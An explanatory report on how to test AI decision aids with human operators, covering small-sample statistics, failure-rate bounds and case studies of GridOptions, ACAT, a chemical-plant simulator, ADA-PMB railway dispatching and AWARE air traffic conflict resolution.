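The simplest analysis is a sign test, which counts how many operators did better with the AI. It gives the probability, p, of a result at least this lopsided if each operator were equally likely to do better or worse. If all eight operators in a study improve, p = 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008. If seven improve and one gets worse, p = 0.07, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. So even if the AI would help nine out of ten operators, a study of eight would reach the threshold only 43% of the time, because all eight would have to improve.

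A strong practice effect can also cause the sign test to fail to detect a real difference. In the example above, the AI saved every operator two minutes, but the four who used it first appeared to do worse with it. Testers can reduce this problem by training operators until their performance is steady and by using an analysis that accounts for session order.

The sign test ignores the size of each change, so testers should also report the sizes. Suppose the AI changes eight operators' average decision margins by +4, +3, +2.5, +2, +1.5, +1, +0.5 and −0.5 minutes. The average gain is 1.75 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 3 minutes. A t-test, which uses the sizes, gives p = 0.01, while the sign test gives 0.07. The t-test assumes that the changes roughly follow a normal distribution, which testers can't confirm with only eight operators. The interval is more useful than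 either p-value because the control room can decide whether a gain at its low end, about half a minute, would still be worthwhile.

Psychologists disagree about how much to trust such small samples. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* argues that small studies usually miss real effects and exaggerate those they find. The arithmetic for eight operators supports this. If the true gain is half a standard deviation of the individual changes, a t-test will detect it less than a quarter of the time. To reach p = 0.05, the observed gain must be at least 0.84 standard deviations, so any significant result in the AI's favour would overstate that true gain by at least two thirds.

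Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, argue that more participants don't make up for weak measurement or poor experimental control. They defend designs that measure each person many times and treat each person as a separate replication. This suits control rooms, where operators are scarce but one operator can handle dozens of overloads in a part-task simulation. If the AI clearly speeds up six of eight operators and clearly slows down two, an average would hide that difference. But many runs by one person mainly reveal that person's habits, so they don't make up for having too few people when the question is about operators in general.

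### Several runs per operator

Eight operators who each complete ten scenarios produce 80 results, but these are not 80 independent observations. An operator who is slow in one scenario will probably be slow in the next, and a hard scenario slows everyone down. A mixed model takes this into account by splitting each result into parts:

result = overall average + effect of the AI + effect of the session + operator's usual level + operator's own response to the AI + difficulty of the scenario + remaining variation

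In the model, the effects of the AI and the session are the same for everyone, while the other terms vary by operator, scenario or run. Without a term for each operator's own response to the AI, the model would treat ten runs by one enthusiast almost like runs by ten people, and the confidence interval would be too narrow.

Eight operators provide only a rough estimate of how much responses vary from person to person. Testers can check the statistical model by averaging each operator's results in each condition and analysing the eight differences between conditions. If the model gives a much narrower interval than this analysis does, they need to find out why. Lau adds that generalising beyond the crews and scenarios tested strictly requires selecting both at random, which testers can hardly ever do.

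A non-significant result from any of these analyses still isn't evidence of equal safety. If operators act too late on 3 of 40 overloads with the AI and 2 of 40 without it, p = 1, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points fewer late decisions with the AI to 15 points more. Repeated runs by the same operators could widen the interval further. O'Hara and Wachtel therefore recommend assuming that performance is unacceptable and requiring the test to disprove it. If testers start from the opposite assumption, a small and noisy test makes approval more likely. Testers can follow the recommendation by setting a non-inferiority margin.

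### When nothing goes wrong

Serious failures should be so rare that a test may contain none. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | One-hour runs per operator, with eight operators |
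|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 1 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7 or 8 |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 37 or 38 |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% | 374 or 375 |

If eight operators each complete one run safely, the failure rate could still be as high as 31%. The same bound applies to the sign test, so even if all eight operators improve, up to 31% of operators in general might not. When there are no failures in more than about 30 runs, the upper bound is about 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of runs. This is known as the rule of three. To show a failure rate below 1%, testers need 299 runs if none fail and 473 if one does.

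*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out that a count of zero adverse effects from a drug means little unless the researchers looked for them thoroughly. The same applies to these tests. If testers count only disconnected lines, they will miss cases where an operator reversed a bad switching action with seconds to spare.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but an operator who checks every recommendation will probably pass all ten of their runs. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a correction for grouped data, the design effect:

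design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of runs per operator and ρ is the correlation between runs by the same operator. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives roughly the equivalent number of independent runs. If six operators complete ten runs each and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 60 runs are equivalent to about 21 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to about 13%. If each operator always passes or always fails, ρ is 1, the 60 runs are equivalent to only six, and the bound is 39%.

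Testers can't estimate ρ from a record without failures, so they have to assume a value or take one from other tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines the same problem for software and finds that assuming independence is sometimes harmless. But in some cases, a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures, because the successes may simply have been linked.

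### Learning about rare failures

Planted errors let testers concentrate on the moments when an operator's response matters. Suppose shadow running shows that at most one recommendation in 1,000 contains a serious error, and planted errors show that operators accept at most 20% of such recommendations. Multiplying the two gives at most one accepted serious error in 5,000 recommendations, or about one every 250 days at 20 recommendations a day. If each bound has 95% confidence, the combined bound has at least 90% confidence.

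This calculation assumes that operators treat planted errors as they would treat real ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar method for AI agents, in which evaluators start the agent from prepared points along a dangerous task. The result holds only if the agent's success rates from those points are at least as high in the test as in real use, whatever happened beforehand, and the test doesn't check this. The equivalent assumption is doubtful for operators, because wrong advice is much rarer at work than in a test.

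The same analysis shows that the limit on an agent's chance of success depends heavily on whether a rescue restores the original situation. In one example, a task has four steps and the agent fails ten out of ten attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, these results limit the chance of completing the whole task to 1% over 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but over only ten attempts if the agent keeps its progress. An accident in a control room can also require several things to go wrong. If an operator catches a wrong recommendation but doesn't correct the faulty measurement behind it, one of the failures that could contribute to the next accident is still present.

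Near-miss measures, such as the decision margin, provide information from every run. If the margins average six minutes with a standard deviation of two, a normal distribution predicts that about one decision in 740 will be late. But an occasional unanswered telephone call could make the real rate ten times higher while barely changing the average. Near-miss measures are therefore better for showing that an AI has reduced the margins than for predicting how often a failure will occur.

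Testers can also replace the operator with a model and run thousands of simulated storms overnight. A simple model needs only a few numbers, such as how long operators take to check advice and how often they accept a wrong recommendation. Testers can use it to find scenarios that leave too little time for any realistic operator, then run those scenarios with real people. However, simulating more storms doesn't reduce the uncertainty in these numbers. If operators accepted 4 of 40 planted errors, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3% to 24%, even if all 40 responses were independent. Testers should therefore run the model at both ends of that range, not only at 10%.

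Language models could simulate operators more realistically, but they may respond to advice differently from people. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports such a difference in a route-choice game, whose all-human part involved 240 people in groups of 20. Some of the difference may come from the instructions, because the researchers asked only the AI agents to anticipate how others would react. Whatever the cause, an acceptance rate measured on simulated operators can't replace one measured on real operators. Before using a model of either kind, testers should check whether it predicts the results of operator sessions that weren't used to build it.

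Several control rooms can pool their results if they use the same protocol and comparable scenarios. Five sites with eight operators each would provide 40 people. *A graded approach to the human factors validation* describes one validation approach applied at four nuclear units on three Duke Energy sites. Lau suggests recording performance during the simulator training that licensed nuclear operators already complete, which takes about five weeks a year in the United States. This would show normal performance and how much it varies. Pooling takes a lot of coordination, and companies may not want to share their operators' mistakes. Good results at four sites can also mask poor results at the fifth, so the analysis needs to treat sites as another source of variation.

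### When the sample is every user

These calculations overstate the uncertainty that comes from sampling people when a study includes most of the people who will ever use the tool. The eight operators in the GridOptions study, for example, could be most of the staff at one desk. If ten operators use a tool and eight take part, the standard correction for a small population, √((10 − 8) ÷ (10 − 1)), cuts the margin of error to 47% of its usual width. If all ten take part and seven find an alert confusing, the developer can conclude without a significance test that most of its users find it confusing.

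The argument is much weaker for rare failures. Testing every operator doesn't cover every storm, every fault in the data or every night shift when operators are tired. An operator who caught one planted error can miss the next, so eight runs without a failure still leave an upper bound of 31% on the failure rate in similar future runs. The staff will also change, so a control room that relies on this argument should test new operators before they use the tool. It also shouldn't offer its results to another control room as proof of safety.

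### Preregistration and blinded raters

Preregistration means depositing a dated analysis plan with an outside party before the first session. In a small test, one choice can reverse the result, as with the ACAT scenario solved from memory. Testers could reasonably keep or drop that scenario, so they need to decide beforehand how to handle such cases. The plan should also specify the pass criteria, the statistical test and when testing stops. Otherwise, testers could blame each failure on a technical fault and start again until they had 60 clean runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that their guarantee no longer holds if evaluators choose the number of trials or the acceptance rule after seeing results.

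Operators will know whether they have an AI, but the people who rate their performance don't need to. Testers can give raters a replay that shows the network and the operator's actions without the AI's panel, and remove any mention of the AI from transcripts. Two raters should score the same runs so that testers can see how far they agree. Lau expects agreement to be worse for rare accidents than for familiar events, so the scores may be least reliable in the scenarios that matter most for safety. Analysts can work with conditions labelled X and Y until the results are final.

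### Separating the interface from the AI

A new AI tool usually comes with a new display, so comparing it with today's tools measures the effect of both together. ACAT, for example, identified places on the grid by bus numbers, while operators know substations by name. The participant in the ACAT test reported that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem without it. ACAT also too often recommended cutting off consumers, which operators do only as a last resort. Comparing sessions with and without ACAT can't separate the harm done by the numbering, a fault in the interface, from the harm done by the drastic remedies, a fault in the AI.

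Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, suggest testing the new display alone, the recommendations alone and the two together. Adding today's tools gives four conditions. In this invented example, the figures are the share of overloads that operators relieve in time:

| | Today's display | New display |
|---|---|---|
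| Without AI recommendations | 80% | 88% |
| With AI recommendations | 82% | 90% |

The table shows that the new display accounts for eight points of the 10-point gain and the AI's recommendations for two. A test that compared only the complete tool with today's tools would find the same total gain, and people would probably credit all of it to the AI. Testing all four conditions can also reveal an interaction, for example if recommendations help operators on the new display but confuse them on the old one.

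Eight operators can each work in all four conditions if the testers use four orders and assign two operators to each. The testers can choose the orders so that every condition appears once in each position and once directly after each of the others. But this takes twice as many sessions and four matched scenario sets, and a test with eight operators could detect only a large interaction. If a control room will install the new display anyway, the testers can leave out the current display and compare the new one with and without the recommendations.

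## Tests of AI-assisted control in grid, rail and process control rooms

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has an AI adviser called GridOptions in its control room. In 2025, researchers published a test of GridOptions with every operator who uses it. Three years earlier, an American laboratory had tested a different grid adviser with a single engineer. Researchers in Italy and Ireland compared an AI adviser with simpler aids in a simulated chemical plant. German train dispatchers already receive AI advice about live traffic. In all four cases, the AI proposes actions, and a person decides what to do and carries it out.

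### How GridOptions builds a choice of plans

GridOptions began in a part of the Netherlands where cheap land has attracted many solar parks and the lines have little capacity to carry their power. Operators can pay power producers to change their output, or they can rearrange the connections inside a substation at almost no cost. Lines in a substation connect to metal bars called busbars, and switches called couplers join the busbars. Opening a coupler changes how power flows across the lines. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covers nine substations and opens at most three couplers at a time.

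Operators check the next day's grid in the evening, so they can wait about an hour for advice. In that hour, GridOptions calculates the load on every line for each permitted substation arrangement at each time step of the next day, both with the grid intact and after the loss of any one element. It discards arrangements that overload a line and favours those that stay safe for long stretches, while keeping several options for every part of the day.

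The tool then combines these arrangements into plans for the whole day. A good plan keeps loads low with little switching and few open couplers, but these aims conflict. Suppose plan A never switches and reaches a load of 98%, while plan B switches three times and reaches 85%. If each switching counts as much as 3 points of load, plan B scores 85 + 3 × 3 = 94 and is better than plan A, which scores 98 (lower is better). If each counts as much as 5 points, plan B scores 100 and plan A is better. GridOptions draws many sets of weights at random and finds the lowest-scoring plans for each set.

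This produces far more plans than anyone could read. GridOptions groups them by the substations they use and keeps a few from each group, usually 20 to 30 in total. It recalculates those with the simulator TenneT already uses in its operations and lists them in a table that shows the highest load at each time step. The operator can open any plan to see the loads on individual lines and the switching it requires. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues found that the plans were a significant improvement on leaving the substations alone and on the plans operators already knew. This finding doesn't show which plans operators choose.

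Viebahn and colleagues, who ran the operator study, expect a choice of plans to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because operators have to weigh the evidence for each plan instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. This is plausible when the plans have different weaknesses, but they all depend on the same forecast and grid model. If the forecast underestimates sunshine, or the model includes a line that is out for maintenance, all 30 plans can be wrong in the same way. The variety of plans might also reassure operators who should be checking the forecast.

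### Eight operators and eleven small tasks

All eight senior operators who used GridOptions at the time of the study took part, one at a time, in TenneT's control room. Each filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance and went through 11 small tasks with the tool. The researchers had listed the correct actions for each task in advance. They recorded whether the operator completed the task alone, completed it with help or failed.

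All eight operators completed all 11 tasks, four of them without help. Two others asked a question only near the end, in the tasks on substation drawings, and the remaining two asked for help more often. Operators lost points only for needing help, which brought the overall score to 90 out of 100.

Three of the eight participants came back for a second session. They worked on a few broader tasks however they liked while the researchers recorded them, and then rated workload and usability.

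| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (low is good) | 0 | 3 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |

The operators were least enthusiastic about how well the tool's functions fit together, which they rated 3 or 4 out of 5. The trust score combines several attitudes. As a group, the operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but positive about what AI could do for their work. They disagreed about how much they needed to know about its reasoning.

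The published spread of the usability scores, 0.5 points, can't be right on a 100-point scale. Individual scores on the System Usability Scale move in steps of 2.5, so three scores that average 91.7 must have a larger spread. A spread of 0.5 does fit raw totals of 36, 37 and 37 out of 40, which convert to 90, 92.5 and 92.5. The average and the spread are therefore probably on different scales, which matters to anyone using the study as a benchmark, although the three operators still agreed closely.

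### What the GridOptions scores leave out

The study had no comparison condition in which operators planned the same day with their previous tools, so the scores can't show whether GridOptions made their plans safer, cheaper or quicker to produce. Viebahn and colleagues present the results as a baseline for future tools and future versions of GridOptions, which is reasonable if later tests repeat the same tasks.

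Task success in the walkthrough showed only that operators could find their way through the tool, for example by opening the right table. An operator could complete all 11 tasks and still pick a poor plan for a difficult day.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the AI never gave poor advice during the sessions. They suggest that future tests include less suitable solutions and examine whether the tool helps operators notice and deal with them. The tool is expected to reduce over-reliance, but this has not yet been tested. In one such test, the eight operators could work through saved days from the past year, with a maintenance outage missing from the AI's model on some of those days. Every plan on the list would then share the mistake, so the test would show whether operators question the list as a whole.

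The test also had no high-stress case. The operators were analysing the next day's congestion, so no line was about to disconnect while they compared plans. A workload of 0 may be accurate for that task, but it is little evidence of the workload when operators use the tool during a storm with calls coming in. Viebahn and colleagues note that a more stressful situation might give different results.

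The researchers chose two of the three operators in the second session because they had done excellently in the first, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings. They included the third, who had done less well, to check whether performance made a difference. This is a sensible way to learn how the tool feels to people who know it, but a poor way to estimate the average for all eight operators. Probably only one of the four operators who had needed help in the walkthrough rated workload and usability. The study included every user of the tool, so the task and trust scores have no sampling uncertainty, but the workload and usability ratings do.

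The testers weren't independent of the tool, since Viebahn led both the paper on its design and the paper on its evaluation. Developers had also worked closely with operators throughout, and with only eight users, some of those operators were probably among the participants. The study is still good evidence that TenneT's operators can use GridOptions and don't mind doing so, which isn't true of many control room tools. But it doesn't show that they make better decisions with it. The advice also still goes only one way, from GridOptions to operators, though *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) explores a version that would exchange information with them.

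### An engineer who ignored the advice

The 2022 test of ACAT at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory included the comparison that the GridOptions study lacks, but had only one participant. ACAT, a neural network that recommends remedies for grid problems, was an early prototype, at level 3 of 9 on a technical readiness scale and trained on a single model grid. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid*, describe the participant as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience of control room operation. Pandemic restrictions had made it very hard to recruit working operators.

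The engineer worked in a realistic replica of a control room, but on a grid they had first seen in training. Three of the seven scenarios were easy, three were of medium difficulty and one was hard. The engineer learned so much between runs that the average times with and without ACAT are hard to interpret. Some individual scenarios are more informative. In one, the loss of a transformer overloaded part of the grid. The engineer solved this problem in 468 seconds without ACAT, but took 918 seconds when it came up later with ACAT, although practice should have made them faster.

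The solution with ACAT took longer in this scenario but changed the grid less. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* gives each solution a penalty for the amount of switching and rescheduling it involves. The penalty fell from 369 without ACAT to 182 with it. In a repeat without ACAT it was 285, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Judged on time alone, this scenario would have been a clear failure for ACAT. However, in four of the seven scenarios, the engineer changed the grid more with ACAT than without it.

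Another scenario shows why testers should score what operators do as well as what they plan. With ACAT available, the engineer found a solution on the study screen that removed every violation. On the screen that represented the real grid, the engineer then left out one of the actions, confident that the rest would be enough, and some violations remained.

The engineer's trust in ACAT was low, averaging between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale in five of the seven scenarios, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written operating procedures. Confidence in ACAT's reliability and competence fell quickly after the first scenario. The engineer also reported having too little time with ACAT to judge its reliability.

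Workload ratings hardly differed between the conditions. They averaged less than 2 on a scale from 0 to 5 for mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. The heart signal suggested a slightly higher load with ACAT. Wenskovitch and colleagues think the engineer may have been working hard to judge advice they didn't trust.

According to Wenskovitch and colleagues, the engineer often disregarded ACAT's recommendations and preferred the manual and their own knowledge. The test therefore compared having ACAT available with not having it, and the small differences in performance are weak evidence of what would happen if an operator followed its advice. Testers can separate the effect of having ACAT from the effect of following its advice by recording, for each recommendation, whether the operator read it, tried it in the simulator and used it.

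The study was meant to give the developers early feedback and did that well, though it would be worthless as a validation. A few days with one knowledgeable person revealed that ACAT used unfamiliar location numbers and cut off consumers too readily. The developers could fix both problems before asking a control room to release its staff.

### Four groups in a simulated chemical plant

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some university staff, and their average age was 25. Each of the four groups had one more aid than the group before. Each participant had an hour of training and then an hour for three scenarios. The analysis used data from 87 participants.

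| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI adviser | Participants analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not ranked | On paper | No | 22 |
| 2 | Ranked by priority | On paper | No | 23 |
| 3 | Ranked by priority | On screen | No | 21 |
| 4 | Ranked by priority | On screen | Yes | 21 |

Comparing each group with the one before it separates the AI's effect from that of better alarms and more convenient procedures.

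The first two scenarios concerned a methanol tank. Nitrogen fills the space above the liquid, and when its supply fails, the pressure drops as the pump draws methanol out. In the first scenario, the participant had to control the nitrogen by hand. In the second, they had to switch to a slow-starting backup supply and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. In the third, harder scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. Only a worker in the plant could repair the fault, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the eighteenth minute.

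*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) explains how the AI adviser combined two methods. A probabilistic model of the plant identified the likely fault, predicted the next ten minutes and chose the actions with the best expected outcome. It could only recommend a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour. A second program, trained by trial and error in simulation, then suggested an exact value, such as 5.6. The adviser used that value only if it fell inside the range, so the more opaque program could not move the advice outside the limits set by the more transparent model.

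Ranking the alarms helped most in the alarm flood, where group 2 made fewer errors than group 1 (p = 0.034). Moving the procedures from paper to screen made little difference. Three of the 31 statistical tests comparing groups 2 and 3 were significant, and one or two would be expected by chance alone.

The AI had a much clearer effect, at least in the two simpler scenarios. These are the average times from the start of the fault until participants took manual control, as Mietkiewicz and colleagues report them for what appear to be groups 3 and 4:

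| Scenario | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nitrogen control fails | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| 2. Nitrogen supply fails | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| 3. Cooling fault with alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The first two differences are far too large to be due to chance, while the third could be (p = 0.14). Participants with the AI also restored the pressure sooner in both tank scenarios and had fewer alarms to deal with. But the AI made no detectable difference to the error rate in any scenario. It mainly helped people do sooner what most would have managed anyway, which is still valuable in a plant where a delay can damage equipment.

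In the alarm flood, the third scenario, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. The AI group also had a shorter "response time", 680 seconds against 788, but this difference could be chance. Mietkiewicz and colleagues list the shorter time as a sign of better performance. However, Amazu and colleagues (2025) define the measure differently for this scenario, as how long the participant kept the reactor under control, which would mean the AI group did slightly worse. Under either definition, the experiment gives no good evidence that the AI helped in the situation where operators most need help.

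### Faster, but less aware?

The experimenters also questioned participants about the situation while the simulation was running. The AI group scored clearly lower on monitoring the plant and on intervening in it, but the difference in planning was not significant. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants relied too heavily on the AI, while those who worked through the full procedures took longer but understood more.

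Over-reliance may well explain the AI group's lower scores, which would be an important finding, but so may differences in the questions and when they were asked. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) gives separate versions of two of the three questions for the AI group. Other participants had to say which alarm to check first and why, while the AI group had to say what the adviser's message was about. Many participants heard the first question around the sixth minute, but the AI group could hear it as early as the second, with less time to understand the fault. The groups didn't differ on a questionnaire, identical for everyone, in which participants rated their own awareness.

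The evidence that the AI reduced workload is even weaker. Total workload scores didn't differ significantly between the groups. The AI group reported less frustration, which is a benefit but isn't the same as having less to think about. Its average heart rate was also somewhat lower, but the heart data came from only 31 people and the difference was borderline (p = 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another).

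The AI group's times also combine several effects. The adviser detected the fault early, named it, warned of the consequences and gave a shorter procedure than the standard one. A fifth group with the early warning but no recommendation would have shown how much of the gain came from the warning alone. If most of it did, a plant could get nearly the same benefit from a better alarm.

Participants' use of the AI adviser varied more than the averages indicate. Amazu and colleagues (2024) observed that many ignored it and followed the on-screen procedures, while some turned to it only when they were running out of time. Others tried to follow the adviser and the procedures at once. When the two seemed to conflict, participants tended to abandon the AI. Several were slow to notice its suggestions, and some skipped crucial steps while using it.

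One participant shut down the plant by accident. The button that closed a window and the emergency shutdown button were both blue. The designers had already changed the shutdown button's colour once because an earlier participant had confused the two. An error like this is unrelated to the quality of the AI's advice, but in a test that counted only shutdowns, it would count against whichever condition it happened in.

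Amazu and colleagues (2024) recommend that operators first use their own judgement and see the AI's suggestions only if they choose to. This might protect operators' understanding of the process, but the experiment did not test it. However, the AI group's advantage in the tank scenarios came at least partly from learning of the fault early. An AI that waited to be asked would lose that advantage unless it still warned operators immediately and withheld only its suggested remedy.

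The faults in all three scenarios were in the plant and not in the AI, so the experiment can't show how often participants would have accepted wrong advice. It also can't show how experienced operators would have behaved. They would probably have recognised some of the faults without help, which would reduce the AI's advantage, and they might have been quicker to notice a bad recommendation.

### ADA-PMB on German railways

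In Germany, an AI called ADA-PMB advises dispatchers who manage real trains. DB InfraGO, which runs most of the country's rail network, first tried it on the Berlin S-Bahn in 2020. By November 2025 it was active on routes around Frankfurt, between Munich and Lindau, between Stuttgart and Plochingen, and in North Rhine-Westphalia, according to a Railway Gazette International report on a talk by Hannah Richta, DB InfraGO's head of algorithms for operations.

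ADA-PMB combines train positions with the available track and operating rules, and may then suggest a different route, a change to a train's stops or a place for one train to wait while another passes. It produces recommendations within 60 seconds and delivers them at one-minute intervals, so nearly two minutes could pass between a breakdown and advice that takes it into account. In November 2025 the advice appeared on a separate display, so dispatchers had to look away from their usual screens to read it.

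Where traffic is dense, the dispatcher accepts or rejects each recommendation and telephones the decision to a signaller, who operates the switches and signals. On parts of the Munich–Lindau line, one person does both jobs. The existing safety systems still check every movement. Germany's Federal Network Agency, which regulates competition on the railways, also checks that the recommendations don't favour Deutsche Bahn's own trains over those of other companies. Testers could easily overlook such favouritism, because an unfair recommendation may still reduce total delay.

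The railway's safety systems work independently of ADA-PMB, so the main question for a test is whether it reduces delays. Railway Gazette International's report of Richta's talk gives no figures for delays or for how many recommendations dispatchers accept. Five years of pilots show that the system can work alongside dispatchers in live operation, but without such figures they don't show that it makes trains more punctual.

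Dispatchers may accept mostly the obvious recommendations, which they would have thought of themselves, and reject the unusual ones that could have saved the most time, so an acceptance rate alone would not show how much the recommendations help. For each rejected recommendation, testers could simulate what would have happened if the dispatcher had followed it. They would first have to check whether the AI's data was complete. Richta stressed that the AI needs accurate data on maintenance and closed tracks, and a dispatcher may reject a recommendation because they know about a closure that is missing from that data.

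DB InfraGO planned to move the advice onto the dispatchers' normal screens by December 2026. From 2027 it wanted to extend the system to more of the country and replace the telephone calls with digital messages, and to have all functions in place by the end of that year. Digital messages would make testing much easier, because the system could log when each recommendation arrived, what the dispatcher decided and how long the decision took. If DB InfraGO chose at random which regions receive ADA-PMB first, it could also make a fair comparison between their delays and those in regions still waiting.

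### The designs compared

| Test | People | Compared with | Deliberately wrong advice | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions, 2025 | All 8 users; 3 in free use | Nothing | No | Operators can use the tool | No measure of decision quality |
| ACAT, 2022 | 1 research engineer | The same person without the AI | No | Specific faults in the advice and its wording | One person, with strong practice effects |
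| Chemical plant, 2024–2025 | 87 analysed, mostly students | Three groups with simpler aids | No | Faster response to simple faults | No experienced operators |
| ADA-PMB, since 2020 | Dispatchers and signallers at work | No published comparison | Not possible on live traffic | Use in daily operation | No published effect on delays |

The test with the right participants had no comparison condition, and few such people took part in the test with the best comparison. TenneT could combine the strengths of both tests by having its operators do the evening's planning task with their existing tools, with a better display of the same forecasts, and with GridOptions. That would take several evenings from each of eight people, which is a lot to ask of a control room but far less demanding than recruiting 92 people.

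None of these tests measured the rate of over-reliance, because none planted errors and counted how many people accepted them. The closest thing to planted errors was ACAT's frequent proposals to cut off consumers. The engineer solved every scenario without following them, but they were easy to recognise as a last resort, and plausible mistakes would be a harder test.

### AI4REALNET's assistants

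The GridOptions study received funding from AI4REALNET, so it is one of that project's results on assistance for grid operators. The project's next grid assistant is part of an open-source platform called AINETUS. AI4REALNET (2026) shows a design that connects the InteractiveAI screen and the Grid2Op simulator to several AI agents and an alarm function. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* adds that the platform will include fast power flow calculations and uncertainty estimates, and that the LF Energy foundation will host it so that no single organisation owns it.

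Open software would let a second control room repeat a test with the same assistant and scenarios, which is hardly possible with a tool built into one company's systems. It would also let outsiders choose which errors to plant. But the GridOptions scores would make a poor benchmark for an assistant that handles overloads as they happen, because operators with ten minutes to relieve an overloaded line will report a higher workload however good the assistant is.

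Testers of the project's railway assistant need to record how delays spread, as well as dispatchers' ratings of workload and trust. Dispatchers may find the assistant pleasant and trustworthy without noticing that it has moved a delay from a busy junction to a branch line.

### Testing an assistant that answers questions

Unlike these tools, an assistant built on a language model would let operators ask questions in their own words. It might explain an alarm, find the right procedure or summarise the last shift. It could also avoid ACAT's problem with unfamiliar numbers by using the names operators use. But free conversation makes a controlled test harder, because two operators in the same scenario will ask different questions, and the assistant may answer the same question differently each time.

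Testers can deal with this by sending every operator the same prepared messages at a few fixed moments in each scenario and leaving the conversation free the rest of the time. They can compare operators' reactions to the prepared messages directly. For the free conversation, they need to save every question and answer, record the model version, and have experts judge the answers afterwards.

Testers should also score each step of an answer separately, rather than record only whether the operator accepted the answer. A six-step reply may contain five correct steps and one that would open the wrong breaker. An operator who carries out the five and questions the sixth has used the assistant well, while one who rejects the whole reply has lost useful help.

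The choice of baseline matters as much here as it did in the chemical plant. A fair test compares the language model with the best simple tool that the control room could install instead, such as a good search function, because operators with either one would almost certainly find a procedure faster than operators with a paper binder. Participants in the chemical plant abandoned the AI when it seemed to contradict the official procedure, so the scenarios should include real contradictions, some where the procedure is right and some where it is out of date.

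## Tests of AI advice with air traffic controllers

An air traffic controller who gets advice about two converging aircraft has minutes to act on it while also watching the rest of the sector, whereas TenneT's grid operators can spend an evening comparing plans. Researchers have therefore tried to make such advice easier to accept, mainly by explaining it or by fitting it to each controller's habits. Either method could also make wrong advice easier to accept, so a test has to measure acceptance and correctness separately.

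### From a predicted conflict to an instruction

A conflict detection tool projects the path of every aircraft and finds when each pair will be closest. If two aircraft will then be within both separation limits (5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically), the tool reports a conflict. A resolution tool also proposes an instruction that would prevent the conflict, such as a new heading, level or speed. The controller decides whether to give that instruction to the pilot.

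Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, describe a tool of this kind from AWARE, a European project that is building an AI assistant for controllers. The assistant uses AI, but the tool that works out the instructions follows fixed rules. The researchers tried it on recorded flights whose timing they had changed to create conflicts. In one case, aircraft A is cruising at 37,000 feet while aircraft B descends towards the same level from 39,000. In two minutes they will be 1.5 miles apart at almost the same height. Aircraft C is cruising nearby at 38,000 feet. The tool checks nine instructions:

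| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| A flies straight to its second or third waypoint (two options) | No conflict, but the next sector must agree |
| A climbs 1,000 or 2,000 feet (two options) | Conflict with C, and too close to B |
| B flies straight to its second or third waypoint (two options) | Conflict with C |
| B descends only 1,000 feet, or levels off on the way down (two options) | Conflict with C |
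| B descends 2,000 feet | Conflict with A |

Levelling B off at 38,000 feet would separate it from A, but C is already at that height. A controller therefore has to check any advice against all nearby traffic, not only the two aircraft in the alert.

The controller may also run out of time to use the advice. The tool tests whether an instruction still works if the controller gives it immediately, 15 seconds later or 30 seconds later. After that, the tool has to recalculate. Both safe options need the agreement of the next sector's controller, and that conversation counts as part of the lead time and could easily take more than 30 seconds.

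Before giving an instruction, the controller also needs to know whether the aircraft will later need a second instruction to return to its route. Other checks depend on local knowledge. Neighbouring sectors may require different distances between aircraft, for example, and the wind may make an aircraft faster or slower than the tool predicts.

### What controllers wanted from AWARE

In November 2025, controllers tried the AWARE tool at the control centre in Malmö, Sweden. The instruction it selected appeared next to the aircraft on the radar screen, and controllers could accept it with a left click or dismiss it with a right click. The researchers then interviewed nine controllers from several air navigation services. The interviews can help improve the design, but they did not measure workload or safety.

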